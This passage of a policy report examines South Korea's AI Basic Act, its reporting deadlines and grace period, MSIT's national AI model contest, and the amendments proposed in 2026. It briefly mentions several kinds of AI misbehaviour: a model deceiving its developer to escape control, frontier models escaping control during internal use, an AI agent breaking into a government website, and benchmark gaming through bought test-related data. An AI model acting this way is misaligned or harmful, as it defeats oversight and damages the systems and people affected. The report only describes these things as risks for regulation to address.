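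Accidents have shorter reporting deadlines, which MSIT tightened while it wrote the rules. The September 2025 draft allowed seven days to report a serious incident. The January 2026 guidelines and the August 2026 draft notice both call for a first report within 24 hours of the developer learning of the incident. They also call for a report on the immediate response within seven days, and a final report within fifteen days on the cause, the damage and how the company will prevent a repeat.

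The alliance objected that this was too fast. It pointed out that Europe generally allows 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, with shorter limits for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days may be too short to find out why a complicated model failed. The 24-hour report is easier to defend because the company only has to tell the ministry that something has happened.

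A better objection was that the draft notice defines accidents too broadly. It includes any case in which a risk to basic rights becomes real. The Korean constitution protects many rights, including privacy, reputation and property, so a chatbot's false statement about someone could count as an accident. The alliance warned that companies might then assess fewer risks so that they would have fewer accidents to report.

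The alliance proposed limiting reports to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. But this would exclude some of the most useful warnings. California's law, which the alliance offered as a model, also covers a system that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt.

Another dispute is about companies that modify somebody else's model. Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company adds 10^25, bringing the total above the threshold. Under the draft notice, if the change counts as substantial and the other conditions hold, the entire safety duty falls on the Korean company and none on the original developer. The alliance wanted the modifier to be responsible only for risks from its own changes, since it may never have seen the original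 training data or test results. That is fair to the modifier, but unless the original developer also has a duty, nobody would have to assess the dangers in the original model.

### Who asked for what

Companies had begun asking for more time long before there was a draft. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported a call for a grace period of two to three years at a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, where industry representatives also raised concerns about high-impact AI, watermarks and MSIT's power to investigate. Lawmakers later proposed a bill to suspend some of the duties on companies. The Human Rights Commission asked the Speaker to have the Assembly consider the bill carefully, MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* reported on 1 September 2025.

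On 21 December, the commission also criticised the draft decree. Its recommendations appear in a joint statement by Digital Justice Network, the Consumers Union of Korea and other civic groups, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The commission wanted a lower compute threshold and protection for affected persons, such as job applicants and patients. It warned that intelligence, defence and police chiefs could exempt AI from the Act too freely on grounds of national security. It also asked MSIT to delete the exceptions to investigations, because the Act had not authorised any.

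Those exceptions let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for private gain or to obstruct the officials' work. The first is harmless, since officials with proof can go straight to an order. The second is more troubling, because an employee's report of a dangerous model may be true even if the employee is also in a pay dispute with the developer. The Business Software Alliance thought the exceptions were too vague, but it wanted to limit investigations further by requiring officials to have reasonable grounds before any investigation and a court's permission before entering a company's premises.

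Enough is known about the final rules to compare some of the requests with the results.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the duties on companies | Business Software Alliance | Duties took effect, but MSIT deferred most enforcement |
| Stop using training compute | Business Software Alliance | MSIT kept it |
| Accept machine-readable labels alone for AI content | Business Software Alliance | Users must also get one notice that people can perceive |
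| Count only Korean revenue when deciding which foreign firms need a local representative | Business Software Alliance | MSIT kept total revenue |
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | Human Rights Commission | MSIT kept 10^26 |
| Keep records on high-impact AI for ten years | Human Rights Commission | MSIT kept five years |

The ministry rejected some of what industry wanted. In September it had been willing to accept invisible, machine-readable labels alone, but in November it added the notice for people and kept it despite the alliance's protests.

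By contrast, a less noticed change loosened the rules for smaller foreign companies. Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who among other things submits their safety results to MSIT. The November draft extended this requirement to smaller foreign companies if MSIT had asked them for data after an AI accident. Under the final decree, these smaller companies need a representative only if MSIT has fined them for disobeying an order. Because fines were on hold, that rule could hardly apply to anyone in the first year.

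American trade groups also applied pressure. In October the CCIA, which represents large technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about transparency, impact assessments and the way MSIT would identify high-impact AI (CCIA 2025). South Korea was then negotiating tariffs with the United States. On 14 November, two days after the comment period opened, the two governments published a joint fact sheet promising that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation.

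The fact sheet mentioned network fees and online platforms but not AI, and the 10^26 figure was already in the September draft. Nothing suggests that trade pressure changed the threshold, though it may have made the ministry more cautious in general. The final rules do not seem to have alarmed the US government. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, calls the system flexible and Korea an attractive market.

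On 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, MSIT announced that it would finish the decree without major amendments and would not suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Two days is very little time to consider objections from a national human rights body, but MSIT had been collecting opinions since September and had probably already heard much of what it was told in December. The civic groups inferred that an explanatory session held on the day of the announcement was mainly for industry, though they acknowledged that nobody had published what was discussed there.

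### What the grace period suspends

Published accounts of the grace period conflict, mainly because MSIT changed the plan. In September 2025 it intended to defer only fines, and officials could still have investigated companies and ordered them to correct breaches. The November press release also mentioned only fines. By the time the Act took effect, the ministry had extended the grace period to investigations.

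The Business Software Alliance had asked for something close to this. It argued in December that a pause in fines would not help companies much if officials could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue orders, since an investigation could expose business secrets and damage a company's reputation. The alliance wanted the duties themselves suspended. MSIT refused, but deferring investigations removed most of the burden the alliance had described. Korean start-ups had also complained about investigations, so the alliance may not have been the only influence on the decision.

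Shin & Kim include corrective orders in what MSIT has put on hold, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue them. Both can be right, because the Act still gives MSIT the power to issue orders, but the ministry has announced that it will generally not start the investigations that lead to them.

MSIT may still investigate during the grace period in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. Jie's report on the day the Act took effect omits this exception and describes a complete pause in investigations and sanctions. Officials also told reporters that they might extend the period beyond a year, depending on international standards and market conditions.

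The exception suits a faulty medical system better than a frontier model. Article 32 is supposed to make developers look for dangers before anyone gets hurt. A company that skipped the assessment would normally cause no visible harm at first, so its breach might not qualify for the exception until the harm was serious, when an assessment would be too late to prevent it.

The grace period is also administrative guidance, this time in companies' favour. MSIT announced it without amending the Act, and could shorten or lengthen it the same way. Companies still have to obey the law during the grace period, but those that do get no advantage over competitors that wait.

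### The case for learning before punishing

In a survey published in December 2025 by Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports new companies, 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups had no proper system for complying with the Act. They could hardly have built one with confidence, because the decree was not yet final and the Act would take effect in about a month. Fining small companies for misreading rules that officials had only just finished would mainly have taught them to avoid AI.

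Officials needed time as well. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, conceded that the law was imperfect and said, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." The ministry opened a help desk to answer companies' questions, which should show officials where the rules are unclear. The European Commission was also hesitating and had just proposed delaying its own rules for high-risk systems.

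These are good reasons to be lenient with start-ups, but they apply poorly to frontier developers. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations has lawyers and safety researchers, and the largest ones had already promised at the Seoul summit to assess severe risks. None of the surveyed start-ups is likely to train such a model. MSIT had considered varying the grace period by industry and company size, according to The Asia Business Daily's September report. Ending the grace period early for Article 32 would have affected only a handful of companies and, according to the government, none in January 2026.

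Officials would also have learned more under the September plan. By investigating without fining, they can read a company's risk assessments, see which instructions it misunderstood and find out whether the tests detect anything. A help desk hears only from companies that choose to call, and a developer hiding a weak assessment has no reason to call. Min's verdict in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* was on the September draft, under which the ministry still planned to investigate during the first year.

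## National AI models and safety as a condition of support, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 MSIT could fine a company up to 30 million won for disobeying an order under the AI Basic Act, but it had put those fines on hold. It was also giving selected Korean companies the use of processors that, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026), cost about 40 billion won per team to rent. That is more than 1,300 times the maximum fine. A defender of Korea's planning tradition could therefore argue that the state doesn't need large penalties because it can make safety a condition of its support, as it once made loans depend on exports. MSIT's contest to build national AI models, which began in 2025, is the best test of that argument so far.

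### The aim of joining the world's top three

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025 and set out to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. His science minister later cited Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked the country third in notable models in 2025, with eight, behind the United States and China. But that ranking does not measure how capable the models are, and the government wanted a world-class general-purpose model made in Korea.

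On 8 September 2025, the South Korean government launched the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council that reviews AI plans under the AI Basic Act. The committee held about 100 meetings in three months, including an overnight debate, and presented its draft to 330 organisations. In February 2026 it adopted an AI action plan with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. The plan is also the first three-year basic plan under the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for 121 of the recommendations, and the education ministry is next with 32. More than four fifths of the deadlines fall in 2026.

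The plan is openly an industrial policy. It requires MSIT, for example, to acquire at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028 and to found a national superintelligence laboratory by the end of 2026. Seungmin Helen Lee reports that the government also announced a 763.2 billion won fund for technology companies in early 2026, and 8.6 trillion won for research on strategic technologies.

The committee added seven task forces on 6 November 2026, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. One has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the action plan to prepare for superintelligence. Another has until March to develop a method for diagnosing weaknesses in AI security and to write at least three failure scenarios for AI data centres.

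### Officials from AI companies

President Lee filled two of the most important posts with people from the industry. Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at Naver Cloud, became his senior secretary for AI and moved to the committee in mid-2026 as its full-time vice-chairman. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, became science minister in July 2025. Within weeks, both men's former employers won places in MSIT's contest.

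Officials who have built large models can tell when a developer exaggerates the difficulty of a test. Peter Evans valued that kind of knowledge, but he also thought officials needed careers inside the bureaucracy, which a minister recruited from one of the competing developers lacks.

The results show no clear favouritism. LG AI Research came first in January 2026, but Naver Cloud lost its place in the same round, and in August LG came third of four. Outside experts and test users did much of the marking. The appointments may have influenced the ministry's priorities more than they influenced the results, since both men came from jobs in which success meant a more capable model.

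### What the action plan assigns to safety

The plan covers twelve fields, including computing, talent, defence and culture, but safety is not one of them. Several tasks relevant to safety come under computing and data infrastructure.

| Task | Lead body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up continuous checks of Korea's independent AI models | MSIT | End of 2026 |
| Plan measures against AI agents that malfunction, misuse their permissions or get round rules | MSIT and the data protection commission | End of 2026 |
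| Build a red-team programme and a site for mock attacks on public-sector AI | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 |
| Prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI may cause | National Intelligence Service | None given |
| Raise investment in new security technology to about 3 per cent of the research budget | MSIT | End of 2030 |

The first task could become a regular inspection of the national models, but the recommendation sets no standard for them to meet. Apart from the 3 per cent target, the plan sets no spending for these tasks. MSIT's 2027 budget plan, which allocates 224 times as much to AI development as to AI safety, is a better guide to what the government intends to fund.

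One recommendation does apply the old exchange of support for performance to security. By the end of 2026, ministries must work out benefits for companies and public bodies that let outsiders look for flaws in their products and disclose what they find. The benefits could include an advantage in public tenders and lower fines after an accident. Officials clearly know how to reward safer behaviour, and they had a much larger reward to offer in the contest.

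### Five teams and a cut every six months

MSIT launched the national AI model project in June 2025 to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, whose team included ETRI.

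The contest runs in stages of about six months. In each stage, MSIT gives every team GPUs and data to train a model. Evaluators then score the models, and MSIT drops one or more teams and supports the rest for another stage. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that each team's allowance was due to rise from 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs to about 1,000 in the third stage.

This is conditional support in almost its original form. A team keeps the machines only if it performs well, and officials can take them away without proving that it broke a law. But the companies had more say in the targets than exporters did in the 1970s. MSIT discussed the first-round criteria with all five teams and agreed on the second-round criteria with the remaining contestants. For the third round, it planned to have the companies sign a statement that they had understood the rules.

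### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

MSIT had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry removed it for breaking the rule that a national model had to be independent.

The call for applications had defined an independent model as one that a Korean team designed and trained itself rather than adapted from a foreign model. DigitalToday reports that teams could use open-source designs but had to train the model's parameters from scratch. Ten outside experts checked this by reading the teams' technical reports and training logs.

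Naver stated in its own report that its video and audio encoders, which convert clips into a form the model can process, used the weights of an existing open model unchanged. In Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's briefing, an official says that Naver had not asked about this beforehand. After the evaluation had ended, Naver explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small.

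The case matters for safety because the independence rule met all four conditions of an enforceable requirement. It applied to named teams, it was fairly specific, experts could check compliance, and a team that broke it lost its place. MSIT enforced it against the country's leading search company, where the president's AI adviser had worked until recently. It is hard to find a case from the planning decades in which officials punished a favoured firm for anything except its output, but within six months of choosing the teams, MSIT had punished one for breaking the independence rule.

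DigitalToday reports that the ministry then opened the vacant place to new applicants and in February gave it to Motif Technologies, a small start-up. Having a replacement available made it easier for the ministry to be strict.

### The August 2026 round

On 18 August MSIT announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research would go on to the third stage and Motif would not. The result surprised many people because Motif's model was well ahead on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the American testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

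The index made up only a quarter of the marks. The rest came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, and from experts and users. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) gives the best score in each part, and Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, gives Motif's score in each.

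| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Best score | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks: Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 11.9 |
| Benchmarks: NIA test | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG AI Research) | 27.1 |
| 49 professional users | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG AI Research) | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 65.8 |

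Upstage's final score was 69.9 and LG's was 69.0. Motif came last in every part except the index, and was furthest behind in the user evaluation. Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation*, describes a test version of Motif's model that garbled the words of the national anthem. Upstage's test version had made up a verse.

Motif objected that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points, which is the expected effect of converting a 100-point index into 25 marks. Lee Seung-hyun defended the low weight, arguing that the index tests models only in English and that a higher weight would lead teams to spend public money on climbing a private company's ranking. He was more critical of the 35 points that depended on ten experts' written judgements, which nobody could reproduce. MSIT rejected Motif's objection in September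 and said it would explain its reasons later.

None of the Korean models came close to the project's main goal of 95 per cent of frontier performance. The government calculated that this required a score above 57 on the index, where the leading foreign models scored between 61 and 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). SK Telecom won the round with a model that scored a little over half as much as the best foreign one.

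### How much safety counted

The teams did face safety tests. In January, the NIA worked with Korea's AI Safety Institute to test safety and reliability as part of a 10-point exam that also covered mathematics, knowledge and the handling of long texts. The August exam was worth 15 points and covered seven areas, including safety. Asia Business Daily says this exam tested safety in the context of Korean language and culture. That description fits questions about harmful content better than a test of whether a model can break into a computer network.

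If the seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100. LG AI Research, the lowest-ranked team to advance, finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so with equal weights it could have scored zero for safety and still advanced. The experts could also reward safety within their 35 points, and Money Today reports that they credited LG with attention to safe and trustworthy AI. But no team had to reach a minimum safety score.

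MSIT is not known to have taken points or processors from any team because of a safety result. It attributed the three eliminations to low scores for NC AI, borrowed weights for Naver Cloud and weak usability for Motif. The teams may all have done well enough on safety to avoid a penalty, but the public cannot tell because the ministry published only a combined score for the exam. In June 이 reported that almost nothing was known about how the models tested by the institute had performed, apart from Kakao's Kanana, and Kakao was not in the contest.

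The ministry had at first withheld most of the August scores to protect companies' reputations. It published the best scores two days later, after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project, and released the totals on 27 August, when Motif demanded them. A losing team had a strong reason to demand the performance scores, but no contestant had a similar reason to demand the safety scores, especially its own.

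Giving safety so little weight is defensible because the Korean models were well behind foreign ones and anyone could already download more capable Chinese models. A Korean model with a score of 35 would probably have added little to the danger of a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. But even a weaker model can leak data or give harmful advice in Korean. A developer also cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, and MSIT had encouraged the teams to let others use theirs. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that MSIT gave applicants higher marks in 2025 for open-source policies that allowed commercial use.

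### How a safety condition could work

MSIT could have made safety a condition that a high score elsewhere cannot offset, as it did with independence. Before the end of each stage, a team would give the safety institute its model, including a version without safeguards. The institute would test for a short list of dangerous abilities and check whether the safeguards worked. A team that failed would have to fix the problem and retake the test before it received processors for the next stage or released the model.

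This would solve several problems that the AI Basic Act leaves open. The institute would get access to models before their release, which its director told 김 it still lacked. The condition would apply to models well below the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials would not have to wait for the National Assembly, because companies accept the terms of a contest when they enter it.

MSIT could also have added a safety condition after the project began. Between the first two rounds, it added a panel of citizens and changed the benchmarks. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, has described the project as aimed at a "moving target", with new goals and methods at each stage.

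Developers can train a model on questions like those in such tests. Exports in the 1970s did not pose this problem, because foreign customers paid for a ship or a shirt only if it was good enough. Motif admitted buying datasets related to the Intelligence Index, although Artificial Analysis found no evidence that its model had memorised answers, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year* (2026). The institute would therefore have to keep its questions secret and change them often.

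Safety was not prominent in the advice on the third round. 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, collected proposals from academics and industry for a wider range of benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and help for teams that lose. One professor listed security among the things a Korean model needs, but none of the proposals included a minimum safety standard. MSIT was still discussing the criteria with the three companies in October.

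### From a contest to a national champion

In August MSIT also began to question the contest itself. Dividing processors among several teams seemed unlikely to produce a model that could compete with the best, and officials discussed concentrating the money on one developer. Ryu traced this change to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The companies and experts he consulted afterwards agreed that the competition had moved to a different level.

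By late September the press was reporting that MSIT might abandon the third round. According to the news site iNews24, Bae denied this on Facebook and wrote that the government should now think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to help more developers grow. On 2 October Ryu tried to explain the new policy to journalists, but left enough confusion that the ministry issued a clarification the same night.

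Under the clarified plan, the contest continues, with its third stage running until the end of January 2027. In February, MSIT will choose two finalists for a fourth round of support. A separate frontier AI project will pursue a much larger model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in the project, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. Private investors must match the state's money. Development could start in February or March 2027.

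MSIT has therefore decided to concentrate its resources, but by October it had not decided which company would lead, how others would join it or whether foreigners could invest, Ryu told 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. He considered it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He aimed to come close to the best Chinese open models, though ETNews describes the goal as overtaking them.

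The new project could be the first to bring a Korean model under the Act's frontier safety duty. A thousand B200 processors, each running at about 40 per cent of its peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months, a seventh of the duty's threshold. Ten thousand of these processors would pass it in the same period, and Vera Rubin processors are faster.

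MSIT would then have to regulate a model that the state partly owned. Shares can bring useful powers, such as a board seat or access to internal test results, and the government could insist on both before it pays. But a failed safety test would delay a project that Bae calls a future "national strategic asset" and reduce the value of the state's investment. South Korea also had a state-owned operator in nuclear power, where it created a separate regulator.

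A threat to withdraw support is also weaker when no other developer can take over. MSIT could remove Naver Cloud because it had three other teams and more applicants waiting. If it put trillions of won into one company, it could not stop the funding without abandoning the national project, and the company would know that. The ministry already feels an obligation to the contest's finalists. Ryu said that their expectations deserved some consideration in the frontier project, although he did not want this to distort how resources were allocated.

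The best time to set a safety condition is therefore before the government chooses a developer. Because the state is buying shares, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment's finances. MSIT could require the safety institute to review the developer's testing and release plans at the same stage, while other applicants are still competing for the money.

### Developers outside the contest

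Even a strict condition would apply only to companies that want the state's support. MSIT had leverage over Naver while the company was in the contest. That leverage ended in January 2026, and six months later Naver dropped its published promises on loss of control. The two events may be unrelated, but MSIT could no longer threaten Naver's place in the contest. Samsung and Kakao were never among the five teams.

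Foreign developers are a bigger gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most capable models that Koreans use, and none of them depends on MSIT for processors. Bae himself wrote that many Korean workplaces still rely on Chinese models with downloadable weights. For all of these developers, the state needs either a law that applies to foreign companies or something else they want.

The action plan gives companies that disclose security flaws an advantage in public tenders, and ministries could extend this advantage to suppliers that let the safety institute test their models before release. Foreign companies that want to sell to the Korean government would then have a reason to cooperate. The effect would depend on how much the government buys, and it would not influence a Chinese developer that gives its model away.

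## The first year in force, January to December 2026

By September 2026, eight months after the AI Basic Act took effect, companies had sent MSIT's help desk 461 online questions about it. MSIT is not known to have fined any company under the Act or ordered one to correct a breach, in line with its promise to defer most investigations and fines for at least a year. Lawmakers were already proposing to rewrite the Act. By then, the European Union had gained the power to fine the developers of the largest models.

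### Many questions, no known penalties

ETNews reports that 212 of the questions were about transparency, meaning notices and labels, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact AI. The other 132 covered all remaining topics, so the frontier safety duty can't have caused much of the confusion.

Companies complained that the compulsory notice to users left them little reason to use invisible, machine-readable labels. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people could disagree about what counts as the "significant effect" that makes a system high-impact. Sun wanted a statute or binding regulation to settle this instead of a ministry notice.

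Neither ETNews' review nor 김's report on a legal seminar held in Seoul on 16 November mentions an investigation, a corrective order or a fine. MSIT could have acted without publicity, but a penalty under the country's first AI law would probably have made the news. There is no known public count of systems that MSIT has confirmed as high-impact. In January the government thought no Korean service qualified and no model anywhere came under the frontier duty, and no later designation is known.

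One duty on foreign companies would be easy to enforce. According to the International Trade Administration, a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in that year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

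Officials can check these figures, and MSIT can fine a company directly for failing to appoint a representative. But no public list of representatives is known. Publishing one would let outsiders see who had complied, though a short list would not prove that other companies had broken the rule, since developers with a Korean office don't need a representative.

### The July amendments and nine more bills

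Amendments to the Act and its decree took effect on 21 July. Edaily reports that they provide for public bodies to consider AI products first and for the state to support people whom AI may leave behind. 이 (2026), a lawyer writing in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, adds that the government created a scheme to confirm which products count as AI for public procurement. Companies that want to sell to the state have a reason to apply, so the government could conveniently require a safety test as part of the scheme, but neither account mentions such a test.

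Lawmakers wanted to go further, and between 22 June and 3 August they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Seven had reached the Assembly's science committee by 7 August.

| Lead sponsor | Party | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Companies set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems |
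| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | The state designates and manages models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | Public bodies review security before using AI and control its access to systems and data |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | Developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | Companies need not label minor edits such as colour correction |
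| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service companies add labels that people can notice |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | AI that assigns or manages workers counts as high-impact |

Kim Sung-won's bill would matter most for frontier safety because it would let the state designate a model based on the danger it poses, whatever its size. This would address the main weakness of the compute threshold, which can miss highly capable models. The bill's sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI. They overlook Article 32, the Act's frontier safety duty, but the mistake makes little practical difference while no known model meets that article's conditions.

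Officials would need evidence that a model was dangerous before they could designate it. Korea's AI Safety Institute has no right to examine models before release, so a designation might come only after the public had been using the model for some time. The bill would work much better if it also gave the institute that right.

### When a company uses its own AI

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", who either develop AI and provide it to others or use somebody else's AI to provide a product or service. An online shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model is the second kind. A company does not become an operator merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

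It is unclear how the word "provide" applies when a company uses in-house AI to make decisions about outsiders. At the November seminar, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with an AI system it built. The bank could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it has no duty to tell applicants that AI assessed them. An applicant who doesn't know about the system can hardly challenge its decision. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out this argument, but did not claim that the Act exempts such a bank.

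Large companies have the opposite complaint. The Busan Ilbo, a regional daily, reported on 29 October that the Federation of Korean Industries had asked for 19 changes to the Act. The federation objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers.

Both sides have a point, because in-house tools differ so much in their effects. It makes little sense to regulate a program that summarises minutes as strictly as one that refuses loans. Legal duties could depend on whose rights a system affects instead of who has access to it. This would also protect employees, whose shifts or promotions may depend on software used only inside the company.

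The answer could also matter for frontier models. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. On the reading that worries Kang, the developer would not be providing the model to anyone during that time, though the model could still escape the developer's control or help a dishonest employee. If the Assembly clarifies the definition of an operator for banks, it should also settle whether the definition covers internal use by developers.

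Kang also wanted clearer limits for high-impact AI. The Act lists loan screening as high-impact, but it is unclear whether insurance pricing or automated investment also counts. Human review does not remove the uncertainty, since an employee who approves a loan may simply be following the AI's score. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not legally high-impact.

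### When an AI agent causes the damage

Responsibility for an AI agent's actions is harder to assign because several companies may have contributed to them. Suppose a Korean retailer hires a software firm to build a purchasing agent on an American model, and the agent orders the wrong goods and deletes a supplier's records. The model may have misinterpreted the task, the software firm may have given the agent too much access, or the retailer may have given it a bad instruction.

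Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the seminar that the law should distinguish the roles of these companies and require them to keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident. Jung said it should also cover cases where a model was sound when the developer supplied it but became faulty after an update. Jung thought the Act did not address compensation in enough detail, and wanted lawmakers to work out how existing liability law and insurance would apply.

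Jung also pointed out that human oversight may come too late to prevent damage if a person checks an agent's work only at the end, but that approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. He wants the rules to separate actions that need prior approval from those an agent may take alone. Kim Hyun's bill similarly requires companies to set the agent's authority in advance.

Jung nevertheless warned against adding rules just because somebody expects a problem, and wanted the Assembly to study the social and economic effects of new rules first. That is reasonable for costly duties, but companies need to be keeping records before an accident happens, and doing so is fairly cheap. Lawmakers could require record-keeping now and take longer to decide on liability.

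ZDNet Korea reported in November that OpenAI had told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government concluded that OpenAI had not disclosed enough and proposed making incident reports compulsory. If an agent broke into a Korean ministry's website, its developer would have a frontier safety duty under the AI Basic Act only if the agent's model met all of Article 32's conditions. Even then, the 24-hour reporting deadline was still not binding in August.

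### A framework for 477 bills

By 19 October, the National Assembly elected in 2024 had received 477 bills that mentioned AI. The previous Assembly had received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate was about 4.7 times as high. Many of these bills probably have little to do with safety. But the increase worried the National AI Strategy Committee, because ministries and lawmakers could easily create rules that overlapped or conflicted.

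On 6 November the committee adopted a "Korean AI legislative framework" for the whole government. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, describes it as a response to growing demand for AI laws in fields such as medicine, defence and education. It has four principles:

- Ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one.
- They should fill the legal gap in defence and national security, which the Act does not cover.
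- They should make regulation more predictable for companies by clarifying existing duties before adding new ones.
- They should legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law can't handle.

More than two thirds of the questions to the help desk were about transparency or what counts as high-impact AI, which supports the emphasis on clarity. Companies cannot comply well with duties they don't understand, and a separate AI law for every industry would add to the confusion. But relying on the AI Basic Act also favours MSIT, which already promotes and regulates AI under it. The Assembly could amend the Act to create an independent regulator, but the framework gives ministries no particular reason to propose one.

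The committee was more willing to legislate early for industry than for safety. According to 김, it left room for separate laws where speed would help Korea compete, such as for AI data centres, but new duties on companies are supposed to wait until a danger has become real. That may be acceptable for a misleading chatbot, but an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could do severe damage before the Assembly could meet.

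Much depends on what officials count as a real danger. They could decide that the condition is met once tests show a model can plan such an attack, even if nobody has used it for one, which would give the safety institute's results a clear legal purpose. If they instead wait until people are harmed, the framework will delay the rules most useful against severe risks.

The framework applies to the government's own proposals. The committee will help ministries use it and check whether they do, but it cannot stop Assembly members from introducing bills, as many did in the summer.

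### Planning for superintelligence

At the same meeting, the committee created the task force on preparing for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. The task force must propose ten additions to the national AI action plan for this purpose by June 2027. It reports directly to Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chairman, as do task forces on young people and international cooperation.

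The committee is applying familiar planning methods to an extreme risk by giving a team a numerical target and a deadline. It gave the other task forces targets and deadlines too. One has to plan how to obtain a trillion tokens of training data. Another has to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and AI chips, build three AI services and introduce them at five or more sites. Numerical targets suit these jobs because officials can count tokens and try out a service. A target of ten proposals on superintelligence works less well, because all ten could be poor and some might be about helping Korea build it sooner.

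The cyber resilience task force has a better approach to follow, since its scenarios must describe an AI data centre suffering several failures at once and recovering. The superintelligence team could also start from a specific disaster, such as a foreign developer losing control of a model that Korean banks and hospitals depend on. It could then work out who in Seoul would learn of the problem, which connections they could cut and what legal powers they would need.

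That kind of planning would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives, since less capable AI could cause some of the same failures. Korean ministries also have long experience dividing such work. But an action plan assigns tasks to ministries, not to AI developers. If the task force concludes that developers must do something they don't want to do, the government will need a law or a contract, and the legislative framework discourages new duties until the danger is real.

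### Will the grace period end?

The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027, and by early December 2026 no decision to extend or end it was publicly known.

The help desk's figures support extending the grace period for the rules on labels and high-impact AI, which still confuse companies. Few of the questions could have been about the frontier duty in Article 32, so MSIT could let the grace period for that duty expire.

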